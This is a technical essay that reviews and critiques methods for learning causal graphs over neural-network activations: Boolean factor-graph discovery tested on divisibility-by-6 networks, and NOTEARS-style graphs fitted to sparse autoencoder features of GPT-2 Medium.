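A factor graph has two kinds of node, variables and factors, and every arrow connects one kind to the other. *Large-Scale Differentiable Causal Discovery of Factor Graphs* (Lopez, Hütter and colleagues, 2022) uses factor graphs without cycles to study how genes regulate each other. Genes often act in groups, so many of them share the same causes and effects. If 1,000 genes in a known causal order are connected directly, there are 499,500 possible arrows, but if they are connected through 20 factors, there are only 20,000 pairs of a gene and a factor. In each pair, the gene is an input to the factor, an output of it, or neither.

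They fitted their model to 218,331 melanoma cells from an experiment with interventions on 249 genes. It predicted the effects of held-out interventions better than the rival methods. In one fitted graph, each of the 20 factors had about 194 incoming and 116 outgoing genes, and together the factors produced 196,303 arrows between genes. The researchers mainly wanted to predict interventions, whereas Saulus and colleagues treat the factors as an explanation.

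A small network shows how the factors relate to the graph. It has three inputs and three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2,\qquad h_2 = x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3,\qquad h_3 = x_2 + x_3.$$

All the arrows can pass through two factors, $Z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $Z_2 = x_2 + x_3$, because $h_1$ equals $Z_1$, $h_3$ equals $Z_2$, and $h_2$ is their sum. The input $x_2$ feeds both factors, and $h_2$ reads both. In the adjacency matrix $A$ below, the rows are inputs, the columns are hidden units, and a 1 marks an arrow. The matrix $Q$ records which inputs feed which factor, and $R^\top$ records which hidden units each factor feeds:

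$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\diamond\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A = Q\diamond R^\top.$$

The symbol $\diamond$ stands for the Boolean product, in which an entry is 1 if at least one factor connects the two variables. Two factors connect $x_2$ and $h_2$, so ordinary multiplication would give 2, but the Boolean product gives 1. The Boolean rank of $A$ is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it. Here it is two, while the ordinary rank is three.

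Lopez and colleagues prove that adding or removing a single arrow at random almost always raises the Boolean rank of a large low-rank graph. Limiting the rank therefore filters out isolated errors, which helps with noisy gene data.

### From factors to a high-level model

To see how the factors form a causal model of their own, add an output $y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3$ and a third factor, $Z_3$, that reads the three hidden units and feeds $y$. Leaving out the factors gives the original network, in which units influence units. Leaving out the units instead gives a model in which factors influence factors. Its equation for $Z_3$ is

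$$Z_3 = h_1 + h_2 + h_3 = Z_1 + (Z_1 + Z_2) + Z_2 = 2Z_1 + 2Z_2.$$

The state map computes each factor from the units that feed it. Under the intervention map, fixing $h_2$ at 5 replaces only the part of the high-level equation for $Z_3$ that came from $h_2$, so the equation becomes $Z_3 = Z_1 + 5 + Z_2$. On the input (1, 0, 1), both $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are 1, and the intervention changes $Z_3$ from 4 to 7 at both levels.

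Saulus and colleagues prove that this works for every factor model whose factors have no noise of their own. The high-level model is then consistent with the low-level one for every intervention that fixes units at constants, whatever the distribution of the inputs. They prove this by taking the factors in causal order and substituting each equation into the next.

Trivial factors also satisfy the theorem. As Lopez and colleagues note, any graph becomes a factor graph if every arrow gets its own factor, and each factor could copy all its inputs.

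The theorem also covers interventions in only one direction, from units to factors. Fixing inputs at constants cannot set $Z_1$ to 5 without changing anything else, because fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ also affects $Z_2$. But interchange interventions and steering (changing activations to control a model's behaviour) are supposed to set a single high-level variable. Fixing a unit instead changes part of an equation, as the interventions did in Geiger and colleagues' odd circuit for hierarchical equality.

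### Anchors

A factorisation need not be unique. In the small network, we can give each hidden unit its own factor: one from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $h_1$, one from all three inputs to $h_2$, and one from $x_2$ and $x_3$ to $h_3$. This leaves the matrix $A$ unchanged but gives the high-level model different variables.

To exclude such alternatives, Saulus and colleagues require every factor to have an in-anchor, a variable that feeds only that factor, and an out-anchor, a variable that only that factor feeds. The term "anchor" comes from topic modelling, where it means a word that belongs to a single topic. In the two-factor version, $x_1$ and $x_3$ are in-anchors and $h_1$ and $h_3$ are out-anchors. In the three-factor version, the factor for $h_2$ has no in-anchor because all three inputs also feed another factor.

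Anchors let us read the factors from $A$. The row of $x_1$ in $A$ is (1, 1, 0), which marks exactly the units that $Z_1$ feeds, since $x_1$ acts through $Z_1$ alone. Likewise, the column of $h_1$ marks the inputs to $Z_1$. $A$ also shows which variables are anchors. The row of $x_2$, (1, 1, 1), contains the rows of $x_1$ and $x_3$, so $x_2$ must feed more than one factor. In-anchors are the variables whose rows contain no smaller non-empty row, and applying the same rule to columns gives the out-anchors.

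The theorem is that the factors are then unique apart from their order. Both kinds of anchor are needed, as an example from Lopez and colleagues shows. Let $v_3$ cause $v_2$, and let both cause $v_1$. This graph has two different factorisations with two factors each. In the first, one factor links $v_3$ to $v_2$, and the other links $v_3$ and $v_2$ to $v_1$. In the second, one factor links $v_3$ to both $v_2$ and $v_1$, and the other links $v_2$ to $v_1$. One factor in the first has no in-anchor, and one factor in the second has no out-anchor. *Factorization of Binary Matrices* (2020) gives a more general condition, that a Boolean factorisation is unique exactly when a quantity called the free rank equals the number of factors. Saulus and colleagues relate this quantity to anchors.

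They also prove that a factorisation with anchors always has as many factors as the Boolean rank of $A$, so knowing the graph exactly would determine how many there are. In practice the learner has to estimate the graph and the factors together, and someone has to choose the number of factors in advance.

The argument that data can determine $A$ relies on a lemma from Lopez and colleagues that observations fix the direction of every arrow if each factor has at least two parents. The proof makes the unstated assumption that these parents have no arrow between them. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ cause $c$, and that $a$, $b$ and $c$ cause $d$. Both $c$ and $d$ have at least two parents, but reversing the arrow between them gives a graph with exactly the same conditional independences. This graph lacks anchors, so it doesn't refute the two assumptions taken together. In a feed-forward network the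 gap hardly matters, because the order of the layers gives the direction of every arrow.

### What the data leave open about the values

Even with a known graph, the units do not uniquely determine a factor's values. For example, the equation for $Z_1$ could return $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ if the equations for $h_1$ and $h_2$ took the cube root first. The change would be undetectable from the units, with or without interventions. Saulus and colleagues show that the same holds for any bijection, meaning any relabelling that can be undone.

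This freedom shrinks if the equations that compute the factors are linear. Any other linear factor that fits equally well must then be an affine function of the true one (the true one times a non-zero number, plus a constant). The proof uses the out-anchor. Suppose the true factor is $2u_1 + u_2$ and the proposed one is $u_1 + u_2$. Raising $u_1$ by 1 and lowering $u_2$ by 2 leaves the true factor unchanged, so its out-anchor stays the same. The proposed factor falls by 1, so the out-anchor could not depend on it, but a factor must affect its own anchor. The same conclusion holds if the equations from factors to variables are linear instead.

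Identifying a factor only up to a bijection is a weak guarantee when the factor depends on many units. The proof by Sutter and colleagues showed that one real number can take a different value for every possible input. A factor with very flexible equations could therefore encode a whole layer in a single number and decode it for the next layer.

### The training objective

The learner adjusts two sets of parameters, $\Phi$ for the graph and $\Theta$ for the equations, to solve

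$$\max_{\Phi,\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{G\sim G(\Phi)}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{X\notin I}\log p_\Theta\big(x_X \mid x_{\mathrm{Pa}_X}\big)\Big]$$

subject to three constraints: on the order of the variables, on anchors and on sparsity. Here $i$ is an intervention on the variables in $I$, $x$ is a recording made under it, and $\mathrm{Pa}_X$ are the parents of $X$ in the sampled graph $G$.

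**Likelihood.** The objective favors models that give high probability to each variable's value, given its parents. It leaves out variables that the experimenter set. The factors have no noise, and each variable is normally distributed around its predicted value, with its own noise level.

This term excludes constant factors, because a constant can't predict anything. It also treats noise more sensibly than a criterion based on variance alone. In the earlier two-layer example, $v_1 = 2u_1 + \varepsilon_1$ and $v_2 = u_2 + \varepsilon_2$. A single factor from $u_1$ to $v_1$ reduces the unexplained variance of $v_1$ from 5 to 1, which raises the log-likelihood by 0.80 per sample. The path from $u_2$ to $v_2$ reduces the unexplained variance of $v_2$ from 2 to 1, which raises it by 0.35. If the noise in $v_2$ had a variance of 5, its path would raise the log-likelihood by only 0.09, but principal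 component analysis would have switched to it. With two factors, the learner could keep both paths, so it wouldn't need a target to choose between them.

The graph must not contain cycles. Lopez and colleagues showed that checking the small graph between factors is enough, which takes much less computation than checking the graph between variables. For data in layers, such as activations, Saulus and colleagues replace this check with a simpler rule that all the inputs to a factor must lie in earlier layers than all its outputs.

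**Anchors.** During training, each entry of $Q$ is a probability between 0 and 1. The degree to which variable $i$ is an in-anchor of factor $k$ is

$$s_{ik} = Q_{ik}\prod_{l\neq k}(1 - Q_{il}).$$

In the small network, $x_1$ scores $1 \times (1-0) = 1$ for $Z_1$, while $x_2$ scores $1 \times (1-1) = 0$. The scores for each factor must add up to at least 0.99, and the same kind of rule applies to out-anchors. Ten variables that each score 0.1 would together meet this threshold, so the condition is exact only once the probabilities are near 0 or 1.

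**Sparsity.** The entries of $Q$ and $R$ may add up to at most a fifth of the number of variable-factor pairs.

Saulus and colleagues prove that, if there is a limit to how much the learned equations can magnify differences, raising the likelihood lowers an upper bound on the average violation of interventional consistency. Constant factors would also satisfy consistency perfectly, so the bound is useful only because the likelihood rules them out.

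### Recovering known factors in simulations

To test the method on problems with known answers, Saulus and colleagues generated random factor models with 16, 64 or 128 variables and 3, 6 or 8 factors. They resampled each graph until every factor had its anchors, and they gave the learner the true number of factors. For each setting, they drew five graphs and trained at least 60 models per graph. Among the models that met all the constraints, they kept the one with the best likelihood on validation data.

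The main score is the average absolute correlation between learned and true factors, using the pairing that makes this average highest. It is 1 when the learned factors match the true ones up to order and an affine change to each.

| Linear equations | Settings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Into the factors and out of them | 5 | 0.86 |
| Only into the factors | 2 | 0.81 |
| Only out of the factors | 6 | 0.82 |
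| Neither | 2 | 0.63 |

The average score over the first 13 settings is 0.83. When the researchers mixed the true factors with a random rotation, the score was still 0.64 to 0.70, because the matching picks the best pairing and a mixture correlates with the factors in it. So 0.83 is about halfway between a random mixture and perfect recovery. The 0.63 for fully non-linear models is no better than a random mixture scored in the other settings, although ordinary correlation also misses non-linear relations. A measure that captures them gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64. Other measures that should tolerate non-linear changes gave less favourable results, and Saulus and colleagues think explaining the discrepancy would take experiments on more graphs.

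In the smallest linear setting, the three learned factors together determined the true ones perfectly, but the score was 0.88, so some learned factors were mixtures of the true ones. The uniqueness theorem rules out such mixtures when the learned graph is right, so the learner presumably sometimes found a wrong graph that fitted the data almost as well.

In a linear setting with 64 variables, training without any interventions gave a score of 0.83, compared with 0.81 when the data included them. Interventions therefore seem to have contributed little. The scores depended mostly on the structural assumptions, which the simulations satisfied by design. The results may not carry over to neural networks, where the same assumptions are doubtful.

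### Divisibility by 6

Saulus and colleagues then applied the method to five networks they had trained to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 units. The networks took the six digits as input and were almost always right on numbers they hadn't seen. A person would check whether the last digit is even and whether the digits add up to a multiple of 3.

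The low-level variables were the 96 hidden activations. The data consisted of 200,000 ordinary runs and 48,000 runs with an intervention. Each intervention set one unit to a value drawn at random from its usual values, with 500 runs per unit. The researchers tried two and three factors and report results for three.

They compared the learned factors with four properties that the task might involve and, as negative controls, with divisibility by 5, 7 and 11, which is unrelated to the task. If the factors matched the controls just as well, a good match with the other properties would mean little. The table gives the best match of any factor with each property, averaged over the five networks. The second measure also detects non-linear relations.

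| Property | Correlation | Non-linear dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The main result is an average non-linear dependence of 0.72 for the task's properties and 0.07 for the controls. The 0.72 is hard to reconcile with the table, where the best three values average only 0.58 if each of the three factors is paired with a different property. The average could reach 0.72 if several factors were matched to divisibility by 2.

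The factor for divisibility by 2 is the clear finding, and it also explains the correlation with divisibility by 6. Divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 6 have a correlation of 0.45, since every multiple of 6 is even. A factor that has a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2 and carries no information about divisibility by 3 should have a correlation of about $0.80 \times 0.45 = 0.36$ with divisibility by 6, and the measured value is 0.37. The factors aren't copies of the network's answer, because an exact copy would have a correlation of 0.63 with divisibility by 3.

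Some information about the rest of the task seems to be spread over the factors. A small neural network given all the factors explained 59% of the variation in the four properties on average, while exact knowledge of divisibility by 2 would explain only about 30%. But no single factor isolates divisibility by 3. The obvious algorithm also needs the sum of the digits, which the factors match hardly better than they match divisibility by 5.

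Saulus and colleagues note that a poor match could mean that the network uses a different method, such as a heuristic that works only up to one million. That is possible, but this explanation means the test can only count in the learner's favour. One could check by fitting a DAS rotation for divisibility by 3 in the same networks. If the rotation found the variable on held-out numbers but not in untrained copies, the factor learner probably missed it.

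The controls are also easy to beat. The task doesn't require the network to represent divisibility by 7, so almost any summary of its activations would do better on the task's properties. Stronger controls would be principal components, single units, and the same learner applied to an untrained network. The last digit alone determines divisibility by 2, so that property might be easy to find even in a network with random weights.

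### A dense network meets the anchor condition

The method assumes a graph of low rank, and a fully connected network has one, but for an uninteresting reason. Every unit in the first hidden layer feeds every unit in the second, and every unit in the second feeds every unit in the third. Two factors reproduce this graph exactly, one between each pair of adjacent layers. Each factor stands for the whole state of a layer, much like the full copy in the three-input example. Most of the constraints permit it:

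| Requirement | Does the two-factor graph of the dense network meet it? |
|---|---|
| Layer order | Yes |
| At least two parents per factor | Yes, 32 each |
| Anchors | Yes, all 96 units are anchors |
| Good likelihood | Yes, if one factor can carry the state of a layer |
| At most 20% of entries | No, it uses 128 of 192 (67%) |

The uniqueness theorem applies to this graph too, so its guarantee would cover an explanation that contains only the claim that each layer depends on the previous one.

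The sparsity limit excludes this solution. With three factors, the anchor condition also excludes it, because anchored factorisations of a rank-two graph have exactly two factors. But both restrictions also exclude the network's true graph, and neither is derived from the network. Three factors and 96 units make 288 unit-factor pairs, of which the limit allows 57 entries. Once the probabilities have settled, at least 39 units therefore can't belong to any factor. The learned graph can contain at most 704 arrows, about a third of the network's 2,048.

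A sparse graph can still be a useful approximation if most connections have little effect. In that case, the learned factors should be similar whether the limit is 10% or 30%. If the factors differ a lot, the explanation depends heavily on the choice of limit.

The Boolean rank is also a poor measure of structure here because it depends only on which connections exist. A 32-by-32 weight matrix with no zeros has Boolean rank 1, and setting one of its 1,024 weights to zero raises the rank to 2, although the layer's function hardly changes. A weight matrix of low ordinary rank would be informative, because its units depend on only two or three weighted sums of the previous layer. But these sums are unique only up to mixing, since a layer that depends on $s$ and $t$ can equally be described as depending on $s + t$ and $s - t$. The zeros around anchors prevent this mixing, and a dense network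 has no such zeros between adjacent layers.

The likelihood may also favour a poor solution. A factor could read all 32 units of the first layer and compute the weighted sum that one unit in the second layer receives. If the equations can also represent that unit's activation function, they predict the unit perfectly, and the log-likelihood grows without limit as the noise level shrinks, unless the program keeps the noise above some minimum. Such a factor uses 33 entries, and two minimal factors add four, so the solution stays within the limit of 57. A model that copies a single unit would then get the best possible score. This apparently didn't happen in the experiments, since the factors followed divisibility by 2, but training may not have reached the optimum.

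### Inputs and outputs outside the model

The digits were not among the variables. Saulus and colleagues treat them as outside inputs that both levels share, which does not invalidate the proof of consistency. The arguments for uniqueness, however, assume causal sufficiency so that observations can determine the graph they start from. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) defines causal sufficiency as the condition that no unobserved cause influences more than one variable. Each digit influences all 32 units of the first hidden layer, so the assumption fails.

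For example, two units in the first layer, $a$ and $b$, may respond to the last digit in the same way, while a unit in the second layer depends only on $a$. In ordinary runs, $b$ predicts the later unit as well as $a$ does. Only interventions on $a$ or $b$ reveal the difference, and they make up 1,000 of the 248,000 runs. If the learned model leaves 20% of the later unit's variance unexplained even when it uses $a$, choosing $b$ instead lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.02 per sample. The sparsity limit makes such substitutions more likely, because the model can then use one unit in place of many similar ones. A factor can therefore track divisibility by 2 by reading units that the network doesn't use for its answer.

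Adding the digits to the model would remove these unobserved causes, but the network would still be deterministic. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives an example in which $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $Z$, and $Y$ is an exact function of $X$. Once $X$ is known, $Y$ provides no further information about $Z$, even though $Y$ is its direct cause. This violates faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow. The three hidden layers are related in the same way, so a learner that relied on ordinary runs could attribute the third layer to the first and skip the second. The simulations met the assumptions, so they can't test whether 500 interventions per unit are enough to prevent this.

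The network's answer was not among the variables either. The learned model therefore doesn't predict whether the network will classify a number as divisible by 6, and its IIA can't be computed without adding the output. A factor must also feed units in a later layer than the ones it reads, so no factor can read the third hidden layer. If the network combines divisibility by 2 and by 3 only there, the method can't find the combination. Including the digits and the output would fix both problems with little downside, though the dense graph would then need four factors instead of two.

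Saulus and colleagues did not use the factors to steer the network, which they name as the next step. This could be done with their anchors. An in-anchor feeds only one factor, so changing its activation should affect only the units that this factor feeds, directly or through later factors. One could change the in-anchors of the factor for divisibility by 2 and run the real network. Its answer should change from "yes" to "no" on even multiples of 3, change from "no" to "yes" on odd multiples of 3, and stay the same on other numbers. If the answers didn't change as predicted, the factor would be only a correlate of divisibility by 2.

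## Fitting a causal graph to sparse autoencoder features

One can also choose the variables first and then learn the causal graph between them, rather than learning both together. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, do this for GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters). They report that their graph identifies features with much larger downstream effects than other methods do, but they computed the score behind this claim without intervening on GPT-2.

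### Features first, then arrows

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions, called a dictionary, and describes each activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few of them. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$c = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_1)+b_2\big),\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,c+b_1$$

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat h$ similar to $h$ without labels. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable concept.

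Meherab and colleagues took $h$ from the residual stream at layer 12 and averaged it over all tokens of a prompt, giving one vector of 1,024 numbers per prompt. Their dictionary has 256 features, of which 13 are active on each prompt. An extra penalty discourages features from varying together. The features are "task-conditioned" because the researchers trained the autoencoders only on reasoning questions, 300 each from ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. They built a separate graph for each dataset from the 64 features that were active most often.

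To fit the graph, let $C$ be the table of feature values, with a row for each prompt and a column for each feature, and let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of the arrow from feature $i$ to feature $j$. The objective is

$$\min_W\;\|C-CW\|_F^2+\lambda_1\|W\|_1+\lambda_2\,g(W),\qquad g(W)=\mathrm{tr}\big(e^{W\circ W}\big)-64$$

The first term is the squared error when predicting each feature from its parents. This error would be zero if every feature predicted itself, so the researchers fix the diagonal of $W$ at zero. The second term removes weak arrows, and the third penalises cycles. $W\circ W$ squares every weight, and the trace of its exponential adds up all the paths that return to their starting point. For two features that point at each other with weights $a$ and $b$, $g$ is about $a^2b^2$, which is zero only if one of the arrows is missing.

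This penalty, from *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018), lets gradient descent search for a graph without listing graphs one by one. Meherab and colleagues call their method DAGMA-style, but *DAGMA* (Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar, 2022) replaced the exponential with a function based on a determinant, which detects long cycles better and takes about a tenth of the time.

The weight of the penalty matters more than which penalty is used. Zheng and colleagues raise it until the cycles have almost disappeared and then delete small edge weights. Meherab and colleagues keep it at 0.05 and treat the final value of $g$, between 0.0005 and 0.0006, as zero. But a single pair of features that point at each other with edge weights of 0.15 would produce such a value, and Meherab and colleagues' score counts any edge weight above 0.01 as an arrow, so the graphs may still contain cycles.

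The three graphs have 226, 260 and 234 arrows. This is 5.5% to 6.3% of the 4,096 entries in $W$, or 11% to 13% of the 2,016 arrows that an acyclic graph with 64 nodes can have.

### The Causal Fidelity Score

To score the graph, Meherab and colleagues set a feature to zero and measure how much the predictions for its children change. If $D_i$ is the set of features that $i$ points to with a weight above 0.01, the effect of feature $i$ is

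$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}\Big\|[CW]_j^{\,c_i=0}-[CW]_j\Big\|_1$$

The Causal Fidelity Score (CFS) compares 20 chosen features with 20 random ones:

$$\mathrm{CFS}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{s=1}^{20}\min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{chosen}(s)}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{random}(s)},\,0.001)},\;10\right)$$

A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the chosen features have no more effect than random ones. The table shows results averaged over five random seeds.

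| Method | How it chooses the 20 features | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA | LogiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Concept Graph | Most outgoing arrows | 5.729 | 5.461 | 5.771 | 5.654 |
| Tracing | Largest variance | 3.488 | 3.205 | 3.452 | 3.382 |
| Feature ranking | Largest activation | 2.552 | 2.399 | 2.487 | 2.479 |
| Random | At random | 1.032 | 1.032 | 1.032 | 1.032 |

The tracing baseline only ranks features by how much they vary. It doesn't do any tracing, which in the original method, ROME, means rerunning the model on corrupted inputs. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines are "lightweight adaptations".

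$\Delta_i$ depends only on the recorded activations and the fitted weights. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the prediction for feature $j$ by $W_{ij}$ times the value of feature $i$, so $\Delta_i$ is the feature's total activation over all prompts multiplied by the average weight of its outgoing arrows. For example, a feature with a total activation of 40 and three outgoing arrows with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has $\Delta_i = 40\times 0.2 = 8$. Computing $\Delta_i$ doesn't require running GPT-2 again, and the result would be the same even if setting the feature to zero in GPT-2 had a completely different effect.

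The comparison is also circular. The method chooses features that have many arrows in $W$ and then uses $W$ to measure their effects. A feature without outgoing arrows has an effect of zero, so a comparison with one almost always gives the maximum ratio of 10. Meherab and colleagues write that most randomly drawn features have no outgoing arrows, and conclude that the floor of 0.001 and the cap of 10 make their score a conservative lower bound. I think the opposite is more likely. If 52% of the random features have no arrows and the chosen features are no better than the other 48%, the score is $0.52\times 10+0.48\times 1\approx 5.7$, which matches the reported result even though the chosen features have no advantage beyond having arrows.

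The random baseline fits neither this account nor the formula. If about half of all features have no arrows, comparing random features with random features should give a score of at least 2.7, because a quarter of the pairs would reach the cap. The reported value is 1.032 with a standard deviation of 0.034 on all three datasets, although their graphs differ. The baseline may not have been computed from the graphs, so it is weak evidence that the score is well calibrated.

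In two further experiments, a random graph scored close to 1, and removing the penalty on cycles lowered the score to about 4.2. These results seem to support the graph, but the score is sensitive to how unevenly the arrows are distributed, which need not reflect causation. Distributing 226 arrows evenly at random among 64 features leaves only about 3% of the features with no outgoing arrows, so few pairs reach the cap.

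The differences between methods are statistically significant ($p<0.0001$ over 15 paired runs), but the researchers fitted and scored the graph on the same 300 prompts per dataset. The test therefore shows that retraining gives similar scores, but it doesn't show whether the graph holds for new prompts.

### Features at one site cannot cause each other

Even a perfect fit would not make these arrows causal. All 64 features are functions of one vector, the averaged activations at layer 12. The network computes layer 12 from layer 11 and never computes one layer-12 feature from another. This also holds across token positions, since attention at layer 12 reads the output of layer 11 at earlier tokens. Averaging over tokens discards the order of the text, so the graph can't represent successive steps of reasoning either.

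Features at the same site can still be correlated because they share causes. The network in the previous section had the units $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_3=x_2+x_3$ in one layer. If the inputs are independent, equally likely bits, these units have a correlation of 0.5 because both contain $x_2$. A graph fitted to their deviations from the average could include an arrow from $h_1$ to $h_3$ with weight 0.5. This graph would predict that lowering $h_1$ from 2 to 0 lowers $h_3$ by 1, but in the network $h_3$ doesn't change.

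The fit can't establish the direction of an arrow either. For two features, the least-squares error of an arrow from $A$ to $B$ is the variance of $A$ plus the part of $B$'s variance that $A$ doesn't explain. Suppose $A$ has variance 1, $B$ has variance 4 and their correlation is 0.5. The error is $1+3=4$ for an arrow from $A$ to $B$ and $4+0.75=4.75$ for the reverse, so the method chooses the first. If we divide $B$ by 4, the errors become 1.19 and 1, and the arrow flips. The scale of an autoencoder feature is arbitrary, because dividing its values by 4 and multiplying its decoder direction by 4 doesn't change the reconstruction.

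Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, found such flips when they rescaled a simulated system with four variables. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, explain why the problem had gone unnoticed. In typical simulations, variance grows along the causal order, so sorting variables by variance works about as well as more elaborate methods. *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) disputes part of this explanation, but agrees that the guarantee for least squares may not apply to standardised data, because the noise levels can be very unequal.

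Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026) would count arrows fitted to recorded activations as evidence of association, and such evidence doesn't support claims about interventions. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports.

The arrows could instead describe how concepts depend on each other in the text. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit about this. It assumes that hidden concepts generate a layer's activations, and it learns arrows from concepts at earlier tokens and between concepts at the same token. Under assumptions that include sparse relations and independent noise, it proves that both the concepts and the graph are identifiable, up to reordering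 and rescaling the concepts. In legal documents, it reports an arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed", which fits legal writing because higher courts often affirm decisions. But a feature for "affirmed" can become active because the word is there, whether or not the network used "appeals" to predict it.

### What a consistency test would need

Interventional consistency would require the graph to predict what GPT-2 does after an intervention. The test needs features from at least two layers, recorded at specific tokens, with arrows only from earlier layers to later ones, so that the scale of the features no longer affects the direction of the arrows. The test would work as follows:

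1. Run the network on a new prompt and record the features.
2. Set feature $i$ in the earlier layer to zero by subtracting its value times its decoder direction from the activations. This leaves the part of the activations that the dictionary can't describe unchanged.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the features in the later layer.
4. Compare the actual change in each later feature $j$ with the change the graph predicts.

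Let $c_j(x)$ be the value of feature $j$ on prompt $x$, and let $T_{ij}$ be the total effect of $i$ on $j$ in the graph. To compute $T_{ij}$, multiply the weights along each path from $i$ to $j$ and add up the products. The average error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big|\,\underbrace{c_j(x;\,c_i{=}0)-c_j(x)}_{\text{actual change}}+\underbrace{T_{ij}\,c_i(x)}_{\text{minus the predicted change}}\Big|$$

The error should also be small for features that $i$ has no path to, because the graph predicts that changing $i$ does not affect them. A graph with no arrows predicts that no other feature changes, which may be nearly right for most features, so one should report how much better the learned graph does. The variables would also have to include the network's answer, as with the factors for divisibility by 6.

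Computing the CFS from real interventions would be an improvement, but it would still be a weaker test, because the CFS compares the sizes of effects and ignores their direction. A feature could score well even if the graph predicts that removing it lowers three others by 0.5 each, while removing it actually raises them by 5. Multiplying all the weights by 10 also leaves the score almost unchanged, although it makes every predicted effect ten times as large.

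Researchers can intervene on individual features. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied several language models and deleted features that respond to a single word. This significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) has no true graph to compare with, so it tests whether a concept's parents predict it better than other concepts do. Inside a network, however, one can check the predicted effect of each arrow directly.

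### What the dictionary rules out and what it misses

Fixing the variables first protects against some trivial solutions. The autoencoder is trained without the graph or the model's answers, so its training doesn't reward inventing a variable that makes a particular algorithm fit. Only training on the output would reward a parasite feature. A single feature also can't copy the whole state of a layer, since it corresponds to one direction. But a feature could still merely relay the answer.

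The dictionary also limits what the graph can contain. With 256 features for 1,024 dimensions and 13 active at a time, the reconstruction error fell only from about 1.0 to 0.45 during training, so the features probably miss much of the information in the activations. Keeping only the 64 most frequent features then excludes rare ones, which may represent intermediate steps of particular questions. In a graph over several layers, the excluded features would also be unobserved common causes.

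The LogiQA results need an additional check. The paper reports word counts close to zero for these prompts and attributes this to the dataset storing the context in a separate field. If GPT-2 was given only the counted field, the highest-scoring graph would describe almost empty prompts.

A different dictionary could also give different variables. Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse dictionaries can reach similar reconstruction errors, so a low error doesn't show that the features are the right ones. Cho and colleagues compared autoencoders from different families on the same language model. With some, deleting a feature for a word did lasting damage, but with another, the word almost always returned to near its original rank. A causal graph over these features would therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as the network, so one should refit it with several dictionaries.

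Learning the dictionary and the relations together may give more useful features. Song and colleagues compared their joint method with a regression on the features of an ordinary autoencoder, measuring how far a known relation stood out from the spread of all the coefficients. For legal text, the joint method scored 19.95 and the regression 0.54. Part of this gap may come from the joint method's sparsity penalty, which shrinks most coefficients and therefore the spread. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) also trains a dictionary and a feature graph together, and it tests the features by adding them to the model's activations or removing them. For 20 of 26 concepts, an ordinary autoencoder needed its two leading features to exceed the effect of a single feature from the joint method. This is evidence that the features control the model's behaviour, but testing an arrow in the graph would require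 changing one feature and measuring another.
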